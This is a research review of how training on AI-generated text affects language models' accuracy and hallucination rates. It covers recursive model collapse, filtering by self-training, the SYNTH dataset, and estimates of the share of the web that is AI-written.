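To slow the decline, Keisha and colleagues built a training set about world religions and tested the models on questions about the same subject. Accuracy fell by 0.837 percentage points per generation with WikiText and by 0.054 points with the religion text, about 15 times more slowly. Perplexity rose to 170 with WikiText and to 35 with the religion text.

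Over 15 generations, those rates come to about 13 fewer correct answers per 100 questions with ordinary text and less than one fewer with matched text. The difference is large, but the ratio of 15 is sensitive to small changes because the rate for matched text is so close to zero. If the matched model had got one more question wrong by the end, the ratio would have been about 7.

The way they chose the text also complicates the comparison. They kept the 100 WikiText passages most similar to the exam questions, so the training set may have contained some of the answers. They then packed these passages into 8,000 blocks of 64 tokens, but each passage was only about 64 tokens long, so 100 of them would fill about 100 blocks. Unless the description leaves something out, the models must have seen each passage about 80 times, which could stabilize a model whatever the topic.

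The method probably wouldn't help outside the matched topic. Keisha and colleagues acknowledge in the checklist submitted with their paper that the benefit does not transfer. This makes sense if the matched text works by reviewing facts the model has already learned, since passages about Buddhism would reinforce facts about Buddhism but not about geography. The method might suit a model that answers questions in a single field. A general assistant would need matching text for every subject its users might raise, which would amount to a general training set.

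### Is the generated text to blame, or the repeated training?

A control group that goes through the same rounds of training with human text can settle this question, and *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) included one. The study used PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, each with a passage to answer from. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, were first trained on human answers to 5,000 questions. Three more generations followed, each trained on the previous model's answers to the same questions. The control models were trained on the human answers every time.

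Bhandari and Lingthep then checked whether the diseases and chemicals named in the models' answers to 1,000 other questions appeared in the passage. The share of names found there fell by 24 percentage points in the larger model and rose by 9 in its control. In the smaller model it fell by 16 points, and in its control it rose by 5. The larger model's answers also grew from 42 to 60 words, while its control's answers became slightly shorter. Repeated training can't explain these differences, so they must come from training on generated answers.

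This is about as close as any of these studies comes to measuring hallucination against a source. Bhandari and Lingthep stress that it isn't quite that, because the check needs an exact match. If the passage has "myocardial infarction" and the model writes "heart attack", the name counts as unsupported. The models may have drifted from the passage's wording as well as from its facts, so the true rise in unsupported claims could be much smaller than 24 points.

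Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) mainly studied gender bias in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, but their results help to separate the two causes. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 short professional biographies, and then for five rounds on biographies it had generated. In one version, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens, so roughly half of each text was still human-written. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real ones.

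When each round continued from the previous model, the MMLU score fell from 42.1% to 32.1% with the half-human texts and to 24.6% with the fully generated ones, which is no better than guessing. When each round restarted from an earlier version of the model, the scores ended at 39.1% and 37.3%, respectively. Restarting avoided about 70% of the loss in both cases. Part of this benefit is indirect, because a less damaged model writes better text for the next round. Still, much of the decline seems to come from repeatedly updating one model on narrow material.

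MMLU covers law, medicine and other subjects that a nurse's or a photographer's biography hardly mentions. The model can't have learned its wrong answers about law from those biographies, so the errors came from forgetting rather than from learning new falsehoods. Keisha and colleagues' description of their training could mean either that they restarted or that they continued from the previous model. If they continued, forgetting may also explain much of the decline in Gemma.

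Correctness is easier to measure in computer code, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters for five rounds on programs the models had written themselves. For two of the four, including Qwen2.5-Coder, ordinary text about code made up 20–30% of the training material. All four got worse on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems. The share of problems solved on the first try fell from 37.2% to 4.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder and from 28.7% to 13.4% for Code Llama, the largest of the four.

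Keeping only programs that compile didn't prevent the decline. By the fifth round, this filter had raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's training programs that ran successfully from 33% to 90%, but the model still solved only 9.8% of the problems. A program can compile and still compute the wrong thing, much as a sentence can be grammatical and false. Song and colleagues had no control group trained on human code, so they couldn't measure how much of the drop came from repeated training. Their results are also supporting evidence at best, because a failed program is not a false statement about the world.

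### Missing findings and invented ones

In medicine, leaving out a finding can be as dangerous as making one up. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. Each generation learned from the real images, paired only with the previous generation's reports. They started each generation from the original pretrained model to rule out damage from repeated updating.

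After four generations, 40.3% of the reports gave false reassurance by declaring "no acute findings" when the patient had a serious condition, up from 13.3% at the start. Invented findings stayed at about 20%. He and colleagues conclude that the models omitted disease rather than inventing more of it.

That conclusion holds only if hallucination means inventing a disease. An all-clear for a patient with fluid around the lungs is fluent, plausible and false, and if such reports are counted, hallucination rose sharply. The result also shows how a model that loses a fact can end up stating a false one. In a related experiment with written reports alone, masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from the sample by the fourth generation. A model that no longer mentions fractures will probably describe a patient who has one as normal.

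Some of the figures for single conditions contradict each other. Detection of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30% in one passage but rises from 34.2% to 95.2% in another, at a stage when 95.2% of the reports describe the image as normal. One possible explanation is that a word count treated "no pneumothorax" as a finding. The overall shift towards reassuring reports is more believable than any of these numbers.

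He and colleagues also asked two physicians to edit 100 generated discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. The physicians changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, and 88% of the text from the third and fourth generations. Their edits both corrected errors and restored missing information, so these percentages don't show whether it was errors or omissions that increased.

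### Can a model learn its own falsehoods?

None of these experiments tracks whether a particular false statement in one model's text reappears in the next model's answers. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) does something similar within a single training run. It studies reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and gets a reward if the answer is right. The reward reinforces everything the model wrote, including mistakes in the reasoning. If the model first writes that a bridge opened in 1913 but then correctly answers 1931, training makes both dates more likely.

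Researchers collected false statements from the reasoning of six open models and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood among four options. After the models were rewarded for reasoning that contained a falsehood, they chose it more often, by 4.83 percentage points on average. For falsehoods from questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. Taking a statement back made almost no difference to how well the model remembered it. The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, and the models also became less likely to abstain when asked about the falsehoods they had learned.

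So a model can learn falsehoods from its own writing. But the rise was a modest five points, and a model that picks a falsehood from a list may not state it unprompted in conversation. The study also included only one training run, so it doesn't show whether the effect builds up over generations of models.

### Experiments that found little or no loss

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) report the closest thing to a counterexample in *ForTIFAI*. They trained a Llama and a Gemma model, each with about one billion parameters, in six stages. At each stage, the current model rewrote the entire previous training set, and the researchers added a new batch of human text. By the last stage, human text made up about a sixth of the total.

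Their test of factual knowledge gives a model the start of a passage with one true and one false continuation. The model passes if it gives the true one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. With ordinary training on Wikipedia text, neither model lost factual knowledge by this measure. The Llama model's score rose from 64.0% to 69.2%, and the Gemma model's rose from 67.7% to 68.1%.

However, the total appears to include facts from all the batches of human text, most of which the first model had not yet seen, so it can rise as new facts arrive even if the model loses old ones. The Llama model's score on facts from the first batch, which it rewrote at every stage, dropped below 75% between the first and second generations. Its scores on grammar and common sense also fell by more than ten percentage points. Fresh human text taught the models new facts but did not stop them from losing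 old ones, which suggests that developers need to keep their old human text as well as collect more.

An average can also hide losses within a single subject. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic data improved the mathematical skills it was already good at and weakened the ones it was poor at. If the same happens with facts, a model could make more errors about obscure subjects while its average score stays steady. Accumulating data also prevented serious decline in *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), but that result is for perplexity and doesn't show whether factual errors increased.

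Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Regurgitative Training*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 5,000 of its own German-to-English translations, and its translations got neither better nor worse. Training on human translations improved them, and training on translations by the weaker Llama 2 made them worse. In a separate test on questions about Wikipedia passages, smaller models did worse when trained on generated answers than on human ones. But the generated text came from fixed models, and the study didn't repeat the training over successive generations, so the lack of harm to GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about what would happen over five generations.

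Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, report that models with up to 12 billion parameters, far more than most of the other models have, stayed within 3% of their original performance when no more than 20% of the training text was synthetic. The paper deserves little weight, because the runs that lasted more than one round covered only arithmetic and common sense, not factual questions, and because it contains some odd mistakes. It describes the work of Shumailov and colleagues as a study of image generators, and it claims that a warning sign appears two to three generations before accuracy drops, although no model in it went through more than three.

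The studies agree fairly well about what happens when generated text replaces human text, but they agree much less about how many of the resulting errors are hallucinations. The results below use different measures, so we can compare only the direction of change.

| Study | Model size | Generations on synthetic text | Training text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisha and colleagues | 1B | up to 15 | 25–100% synthetic | MMLU questions on world religions | −0.84 points per generation; −0.05 with matched text |
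| Bhandari and Lingthep | 0.5B and 3B | 3 | synthetic answers only | names found in the source passage | −16 and −24 points; controls +5 and +9 |
| Proskurina and colleagues | 0.5B | 5 | half or fully synthetic | MMLU | 42.1% to 32.1% or 24.6%; with restarts, 39.1% or 37.3% |
| He and colleagues | Llama 2 with an image encoder | 4 | synthetic reports, real images | false reassurance | 13.3% to 40.3% |
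| Song and colleagues | 1.1B–7B | 5 | mostly synthetic code | HumanEval+ problems solved | all four fell; the steepest from 37.2% to 4.3% |
| Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues | 1B | 5 | rewritten text plus new human text | true continuation preferred | 64.0% to 69.2% and 67.7% to 68.1%; oldest facts lost |

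## Can one round of training on generated text lower the hallucination rate?

One round of training on generated text can lower the hallucination rate, and it has done so in several experiments, though partly because the models gave less information. Developers who use synthetic text on purpose usually select it, check it to some degree and train on it once. Studies of a single round are therefore more relevant to ordinary practice than studies of five or fifteen generations.

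### The model's own claims against Wikipedia

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) is the most detailed test of which text to train on. Researchers fine-tuned three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each (Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma) to write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms.

The researchers took the training text either from Wikipedia or from the model, which wrote ten texts about each subject from memory. A program split the texts into single claims, such as "Raumer was born in Germany", and a filter removed some of them. The external filter kept a claim only if Wikipedia supported it. The internal filter used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes a claim and predicts whether the claim is true. The researchers trained the probes on claims about other subjects, and they say the model "believes"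 the claims that pass this filter.

Another model then merged the remaining claims into a paragraph. If none remained, a refusal replaced the text. The researchers gave every version of a text the same number of claims, because an answer's length affects its accuracy.

They tested the models on subjects missing from the training set and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Mistral's biographies came out as follows.

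| Training text | Unsupported claims | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the original model) | 70.4% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 45.1% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 33.1% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| own text, cut at random | 46.6% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| own text, checked against Wikipedia | 30.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| own text, filtered by the probe | 23.4% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

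Mistral hallucinated least after training on its own claims filtered by the probe, even though Wikipedia didn't support 14% of those claims. This method worked best for all three models and all three topics, although by only 0.1 percentage points for Llama 2's plot summaries. Training on Wikipedia sometimes increased hallucination, raising the share of unsupported claims in Llama 2's plot summaries from 53% to 74%.

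These percentages are rough. The program that checked the claims agreed with human labels 83% of the time, and it counted a true claim as unsupported if the Wikipedia article left it out.

### Why unfamiliar truths can do more harm than familiar falsehoods

Training on facts that are new to a model may teach it to guess, which would explain Gekhman and colleagues' results on short questions. The same could happen with biographies. Karl Georg von Raumer, one of the people in the biography set, was a geologist and a professor at the University of Halle. The probe rejected the claim about Halle and kept "Raumer published books". Training on that sentence teaches a model hardly any facts, but it may teach the model to leave out details it would have to guess.

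Results from training on one topic and testing on another support this explanation. After training on its own filtered plot summaries, Mistral wrote biographies in which 31% of the claims were unsupported, down from 70% before. It can't have learned where people were born from film plots, so it must have learned a more cautious way of writing. It also declined to write 45% of the biographies. But when it was trained on medical terms instead, it declined only 3% and the unsupported share still fell to 43%, so refusals can't explain the whole improvement.

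The test could not detect one likely harm, that a model would learn false claims about the people in its training set, because none of those people appeared in the test. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models picked up falsehoods from their own reasoning almost only on questions they had trained on. Training on believed claims may therefore reduce hallucination about new people while reinforcing some errors about the people in the training set.

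### How much of the improvement is just saying less?

Multiplying the averages in the table gives rough claim counts. The original Mistral made about 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims per biography. After training on probe-filtered text, it made about 8 supported and 2 or 3 unsupported claims. The ratio is far better, but each biography also contains less than half as many supported claims.

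Some of the remaining facts tell the reader very little. One biography read "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." Two annotators rated the detail in 100 of these biographies from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.95.

Training on randomly cut text produced about half of the total improvement, which suggests that shorter answers matter a great deal. But this training probably also taught the model something about its own limits, because the number of claims kept for each subject depended on how many survived the truth filters. Subjects the model knew little about therefore got shorter texts or refusals.

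The trade-off is easier to see on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The researchers trained Mistral on its own answers, after removing those that the reference documents didn't support. Its wrong answers fell from 32% to 22% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 68% to 59%. The changes were larger for Llama 2, whose wrong answers fell from 40% to 16% and right answers from 60% to 30%. Neither model had become more knowledgeable, but both answered fewer questions and got a larger share of those right.

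Training on the dataset's correct answers was worse still, because Mistral never abstained and its wrong answers rose to 56%. On TriviaQA the external filter also did slightly better than the probe, so the advantage of believed claims over supported ones may be limited to longer texts.

### Answering from a manual

A customer-service model is usually given the relevant document, so it doesn't need to have memorized the facts. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) studied this case using questions about a Samsung television and passages from its manual. They compared self-training, in which Llama-3-8B was trained on its own answers, with distillation from the stronger GPT-4o.

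The researchers had Llama-3-8B answer 534 questions written by people, then trained it on those answers, either unchanged or corrected by a person or an automated method. On 50 test questions, the manual supported the following shares of the models' claims.

| Training answers | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| none (the original model) | 90.8% |
| own answers, uncorrected | 88.0% |
| own answers, corrected by a researcher | 88.1% |
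| own answers, corrected by Llama-3-70B | 82.0% |
| own answers, corrected by GPT-4o | 89.7% |

Training on generated answers didn't improve on the original model, even when the answers were well corrected, and using a poor corrector gave worse results than using no corrector. With so few training examples and test questions, the smaller differences mean little.

Synthetic questions worked better. Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o each wrote 416 question-answer pairs from the manual, and GPT-4o corrected both sets. Three linguistics students then judged 100 answers from each trained model. They found 13 hallucinations from the original Llama, 9 from Llama after distillation, 7 from Llama after self-training and 9 from GPT-4o.

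Lewis and colleagues then added 100 examples in which a random passage replaced the right one and the answer said that the passage didn't contain the information. This brought the count down to 6. A drop from 13 to 6 could still be due to chance, but the rise in good answers from 75 to 91 was statistically significant. Since GPT-4o had corrected all the text, the experiment doesn't show that a small model can improve without help.

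To test the effect of familiarity, they built two more training sets, each with half its pairs from Llama and half from GPT-4o. One set contained pairs that were relatively easy for the original Llama to predict, and the other contained pairs that were relatively hard. On the human-written questions, the manual supported 91.0% of claims from the model trained on the easier pairs and 88.3% from the model trained on the harder pairs, a statistically significant difference.

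Familiarity must mean something different here, because the passage supplies the facts. Lewis and colleagues suggest exposure bias as an explanation. A model continues somebody else's text in training but its own text in use, and this mismatch lets errors build up. Training on text that resembles the model's own writing reduces the mismatch. Alternatively, the easily predicted answers may have followed their passages more closely, which would make them better examples.

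### What distillation passes on

Distillation can also make a student worse at questions it used to get right. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined such questions and found that invented facts were a recurring problem, mainly when the question tested knowledge. The paper's hypothesis is that reinforcement learning had rewarded the teacher for guessing and that the student copied its overconfidence. Consistent with this, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found in experiments on neural networks more generally that students picked up their teachers' mistakes disproportionately.

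According to *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026), a teacher that is unsure of a fact gives the correct word a low probability, so a student trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text learns that word only weakly. Students trained this way recalled fewer of these facts than students trained on the text itself. Whether they would hallucinate more depends on what they output when they can't recall a fact.

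*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* uses an earlier snapshot of a model as its teacher while the model learns new facts.

### SYNTH, a training set written from Wikipedia

Grounded text can replace all ordinary pretraining data. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several European universities, introduces SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The same team built the dataset, trained models on it and designed the tests, so an independent evaluation would be useful.

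The team first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write examples, then used them to fine-tune two smaller helper models. One helper wrote questions about a Wikipedia passage, varying the difficulty, language and intended reader. The other received a question, its passage and a similar passage, and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The helpers processed each passage about 100 times.

A fifth of the questions in SYNTH had a false premise, made no sense or were ambiguous. These called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that models would not learn to answer everything confidently. The reasoning also included symbols that marked claims as certain or uncertain. SYNTH's answers are grounded in passages, but the paper describes no separate check of the answers against them.

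The team measured accuracy by asking models "What do you know about [subject]?" for each of 500 subjects from the Wikipedia articles behind SYNTH. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split the answers into claims and compared them with the articles. The last two comparisons below between SYNTH-trained and web-trained models involve mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

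| Model | Training tokens | Supported | Contradicted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.6B | 158 billion | 42.1% | 11.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 36 trillion | 31.1% | 16.3% | 52.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | 5 trillion | 27.3% | 8.0% | 64.7% |
| SYNTH, 13B (1B active) | 50 billion | 46.0% | 10.3% | 43.6% |
| OLMoE, 7B (1B active) | 5.1 trillion | 33.1% | 7.0% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 16B (2.8B active) | 2 trillion | 36.9% | 7.6% | 55.5% |

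The small SYNTH model clearly beat Qwen3, a model of the same size trained on over 200 times as much text. For the large SYNTH model, the result depends on what counts as a hallucination. It made the fewest unsupported claims, but the articles contradicted its claims more often than those of OLMoE or DeepSeek-MoE. The paper also reports precision, the supported share of the claims that an article either supports or contradicts. It states that SYNTH models lead on precision at every size, but the largest one scores 81.7% in its table, slightly behind OLMoE at 82.6% and DeepSeek-MoE at 82.9%.

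The 500 subjects also give SYNTH's models an advantage, because they were trained on many versions of the articles about those subjects. The team therefore tested the large model on 600 subjects from other Wikipedia articles. It abstained on 67% of them, compared with 20% of the original subjects, and its precision when it answered fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE abstained on only 7% of the new subjects and kept a precision of 81%.

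Across all replies about the new subjects, the SYNTH model averaged 1.5 contradicted and 4.9 supported claims per subject, while OLMoE averaged 4.2 and 18.3. The SYNTH model made about a third as many false claims as OLMoE, but only about a quarter as many true ones. Despite making more false claims, OLMoE would be more useful to someone who wanted to learn about these subjects.

To test hedging, the team sorted the answers by whether the reasoning contained more symbols for certainty or for uncertainty. For the large model, the articles supported 50% of claims in the confident group and 41% in the uncertain group. The figures were 44% and 40% for the 0.6B model, and 17% in both groups for a tiny model with 56 million parameters. The symbols were modestly informative in the two larger models, but a user who discarded every uncertain answer would lose many true claims.

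### Does grounding explain SYNTH's results?

The team also trained two 0.6B models with the same design on ordinary text, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model answered 24.3% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 10.2% for the Wikipedia model and 13.5% for the PDF model. This comparison measures general ability, not the accuracy of descriptions, and it doesn't include a model trained on equally varied synthetic text written without sources. The advantage could come from grounding, from repetition in many forms, or from the examples of refusal.

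Reasoning in the training text may also matter. When the team removed it, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell from 42.6% to 33.5%, while recall of facts barely changed.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives a simpler before-and-after comparison. The team fine-tuned the 0.6B model on synthetic text written from telecommunications standards and related Wikipedia articles. The supported share of its claims about the standards rose from 21.5% to 38.8%, which still left 61% unsupported. Much of the material was probably new to the model, so learning new facts doesn't always increase hallucination, at least about the subjects the text covers.

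Generated text can also stay close to its source without SYNTH's method. *It's All Training* criticises EntiGraph, an earlier system that writes about how the people and things in a document are related, because its text can include claims the document doesn't contain. However, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a hand check of 150 EntiGraph sentences, in which about half were matters of opinion and almost all the rest were factual. The source documents were fairly easy, and the researchers expect more hallucination with material such as complex research papers.

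### Rewritten pages and invented textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared generated text based on a source with generated text that had none, on a much larger scale. They trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Mistral-7B produced some of the synthetic text by rewriting web pages in clearer prose or as questions and answers, and the rest by writing textbook chapters on topics drawn from keywords, without a source.

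Models trained only on rewritten pages learned no faster than those trained on the original web text. But when the data budget was large, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Models trained only on textbooks made notably worse predictions. Textbooks began to help after about 20 billion tokens when they made up a third of the text, but models trained on two-thirds textbooks still did worse than those trained on web text alone.

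In a finer search, the best share of rewritten pages settled at around 30%. Llama-3-8B generated more useful text than the 3B version, but the 70B version did no better than the 8B version and sometimes did worse.

Kang and colleagues conclude that synthetic text doesn't always make predictions worse, contrary to some readings of Dohmatob and colleagues' theory. They didn't measure factual accuracy, and a model that faithfully rewrites a false web page will repeat its falsehoods. They note that the developers of Phi-4, a model trained partly on textbook-style text, acknowledged that training on such text increases the risk of hallucination.

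### How much unfiltered text is too much?

Du and colleagues trained Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters in about 300 runs. They varied the synthetic fraction from 0% to 50% and didn't filter the generated text, so their results should be more direct evidence on this question. On factual questions, the 6.9B model's score for overlap with the correct answers fell from 36.7 with no synthetic text to 35.4 at 20%, 32.1 at 30% and 26.8 at 50%. The score doesn't separate wrong answers from refusals, so it isn't a hallucination rate.

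Du and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers and gets 70% right, the gap is 0.10. In one round of training with 30% synthetic text, the average gap on maths problems rose from 0.08 to 0.14, while accuracy reportedly fell only from 24.1% to 23.8%. They conclude that overconfidence is an early warning of falling accuracy.

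Elsewhere, however, the paper reports an accuracy of 19.3% under the same conditions. If that figure is right, the model had already lost a fifth of its accuracy and the warning came too late. Similarly, the paper's formula for a safe synthetic fraction gives about 16% for the 12B model, while the text gives 27%. These contradictions make Du and colleagues' recommended 20% limit a poor basis for decisions.

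Training on unfiltered generated text doesn't always reinforce a model's existing weaknesses, either. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found that it did not consistently worsen a model's tendency to assume one sentence follows from another because they share words.

### Which conditions matter most

Filtering has the best evidence, because the factuality experiment compared filtered and randomly cut versions of the same model's text. For Mistral's biographies, the probe halved the share of unsupported claims relative to the random cut. But the television manual experiment shows that the filter has to be good. Neither experiment shows that a model can do without outside help, because the probes were trained on claims checked against Wikipedia and GPT-4o corrected Llama's answers.

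Text grounded in a document is more likely to be correct than text generated from a model's memory, but it also contains facts the model hasn't learned. Which effect matters more probably depends on whether the training is thorough enough to teach those facts. SYNTH presents each passage in about 100 versions during pretraining, so a model has a good chance of learning it. Light fine-tuning on Wikipedia biographies may teach the style of a well-informed biography more effectively than its contents. If the model has the passage when it answers, it doesn't need to have learned the facts. No study here compares these cases directly, so this explanation is tentative.

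The kind of synthetic text seems to matter more than its share of the training data. SYNTH models trained only on synthetic text and still described familiar subjects fairly accurately, while a large share of ungrounded textbooks made predictions worse. Kang and colleagues' figure of 30% is a reasonable starting point for rewritten web pages, but it minimises prediction error and might not minimise hallucination.

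The evidence is mixed on whether larger models tolerate more synthetic text. Du and colleagues report that they do. On maths problems, with 30% synthetic text, the smallest model lost 38% of its original accuracy and the largest lost 16%. Kang and colleagues found that larger models benefited less from high synthetic fractions. The source of the text may explain the difference. Du and colleagues trained each Pythia model on its own output, so the larger models also learned from better text, whereas Kang and colleagues gave models of every size text from the same 7B generator.

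## Has generated text on the web already made widely used models less accurate?

Published data are not enough to tell whether generated text on the web has already made widely used models less accurate. The web now contains a lot of generated text, and in experiments models have learned false claims from fairly small amounts of it. But leading commercial models made up names of nonexistent software packages about as often in 2026 as in 2024. Developers also changed so much else in those two years that a clear rise or fall would not have shown whether generated text was the cause.

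### How much of the web is generated?

For a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. Common Crawl is a nonprofit whose archive of the public web supplies much of the text for pretraining. They ran the text of the pages through a detector called Open Pangram. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third.

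The second figure is higher because many pages in a snapshot are older than ChatGPT. But only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, and those pages aren't a random sample of the web.

Open Pangram gives each text a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated), and Pew counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. People probably wrote nearly all the pages from before ChatGPT, but the detector flagged about 1% of them. If it still wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages, about a tenth of the pages it flagged in July 2026 are false alarms, and excluding them would hardly change the total.

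Its classifications of single pages are much less reliable. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Most of these were pages that neither flagged, and two detectors that each flagged a few pages at random would agree nearly as often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. If both detectors flagged the same number of pages, each would have flagged about 5%, and both would have flagged fewer than half of the pages that at least one flagged.

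Detectors also miss some generated text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tried to correct for both kinds of mistake. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They used snapshots from before 2022 to help estimate how often their two detectors flagged human text, and test documents of known origin to estimate how often the detectors missed generated text. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

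For pages only in English, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%, more than three times Pew's 10%. Missed pages alone can't easily explain this gap, because if 32.8% of Pew's pages were generated or edited, Open Pangram must have caught only about 28% of them. The two studies also counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of the pages Common Crawl had captured, and they stripped out menus and similar material. These differences may explain part of the gap, but the true share remains uncertain by a factor of two or three.

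Other researchers have looked only at new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that by mid-2025 about 35% of newly published websites in the Internet Archive were AI-generated or AI-assisted. This matches Pew's figure for dated pages, but both studies used Pangram's detectors, so they could share the same errors. The marketing agency Graphite classed about half of new articles as mostly AI-written and found that the share had stopped growing around January 2025, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026). Even if the share of new articles stays steady, the share of all pages can still rise, because new pages keep joining a web that is still mostly older and human-written.

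| Study | Pages counted | Share generated or edited |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | the same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | pages only in English, August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | new English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
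| Graphite | new articles, up to March 2026 | about half |

### How much of that text is false?

None of these percentages measures how much text is false, or even unverified. For example, if a museum uses a chatbot to tidy its correct page about a bridge, the page may count as AI-edited even though a curator has checked every date.

Generated text is also rarer on the sites that developers have most reason to trust. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many important sites link to them. In the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained text that a model had generated or edited, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The share was about 6% on American university and government domains and 29.5% on .com domains. A developer who favours highly ranked sites will collect less generated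 text. But a small local site may be the only source for a ferry timetable or the opening year of a minor bridge, and models are most likely to get such rare facts wrong.

Dolezal and colleagues tested whether the web had become less accurate as generated text spread. GPT-4o-mini picked out up to five factual claims per page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against them. Months with more AI text did not have a higher share of refuted claims. The correlation between the two was −0.19, which is weak enough to be due to chance.

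This test was too small to be reassuring, though. Each person checked claims from five pages, so the study covered at most 250 pages over 33 months, or about eight pages and 38 claims a month. If 5% of claims on human-written pages and 10% on generated ones were false, increasing the generated share from zero to 35% would raise the expected number of false claims in a month's sample only from 1.9 to 2.6, a difference that chance could easily hide.

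The researchers found clearer evidence for a loss of variety. Pages that looked AI-written were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and months with more AI text had more similar pages overall. Generated text may therefore already be making the web's content less varied without making it measurably less accurate.

### False claims in Wikipedia and in a training set

Some invented content has reached Wikipedia, which developers and researchers often treat as a trusted source. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes articles from the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays people to translate Wikipedia with the help of language models. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French royals, cited a page of a book for the family's origin, but an editor, Ilyas Lebleu, found that the page didn't mention the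 family. An article about the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs that cited unrelated sources.

The association had published over 1,500 articles. Lebleu checked only the first few on a list, so nobody knows what share contained errors. Wikipedia's editors now block a translator who receives four warnings for unverifiable content within six months and then adds more of it. The association is adding a second language model to compare each translation with the original.

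An earlier study, *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), estimated that 4.36% of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 contained significant AI-generated content. One detector flagged 156 articles and another flagged 96, with 45 in common. Among articles from before March 2022, the same detectors flagged 39 and 31, with none in common. Their false alarms therefore seem unrelated, so most of the 45 articles that both flagged probably contained generated text. Flagged articles had fewer references than other new articles.

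An error in Wikipedia can do more damage than one on an ordinary web page. The SYNTH dataset could have included about 100 versions of a single false sentence, and if a model repeated the claim, the team's check against the same articles would have counted it as supported.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces one page from the web into FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl. The page came from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense. Its text came from a Markov chain, which is much simpler than a language model and picks each word based on the few words before it. One sentence placed the Red Sox "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter still classified the text as English with 98.5% confidence.

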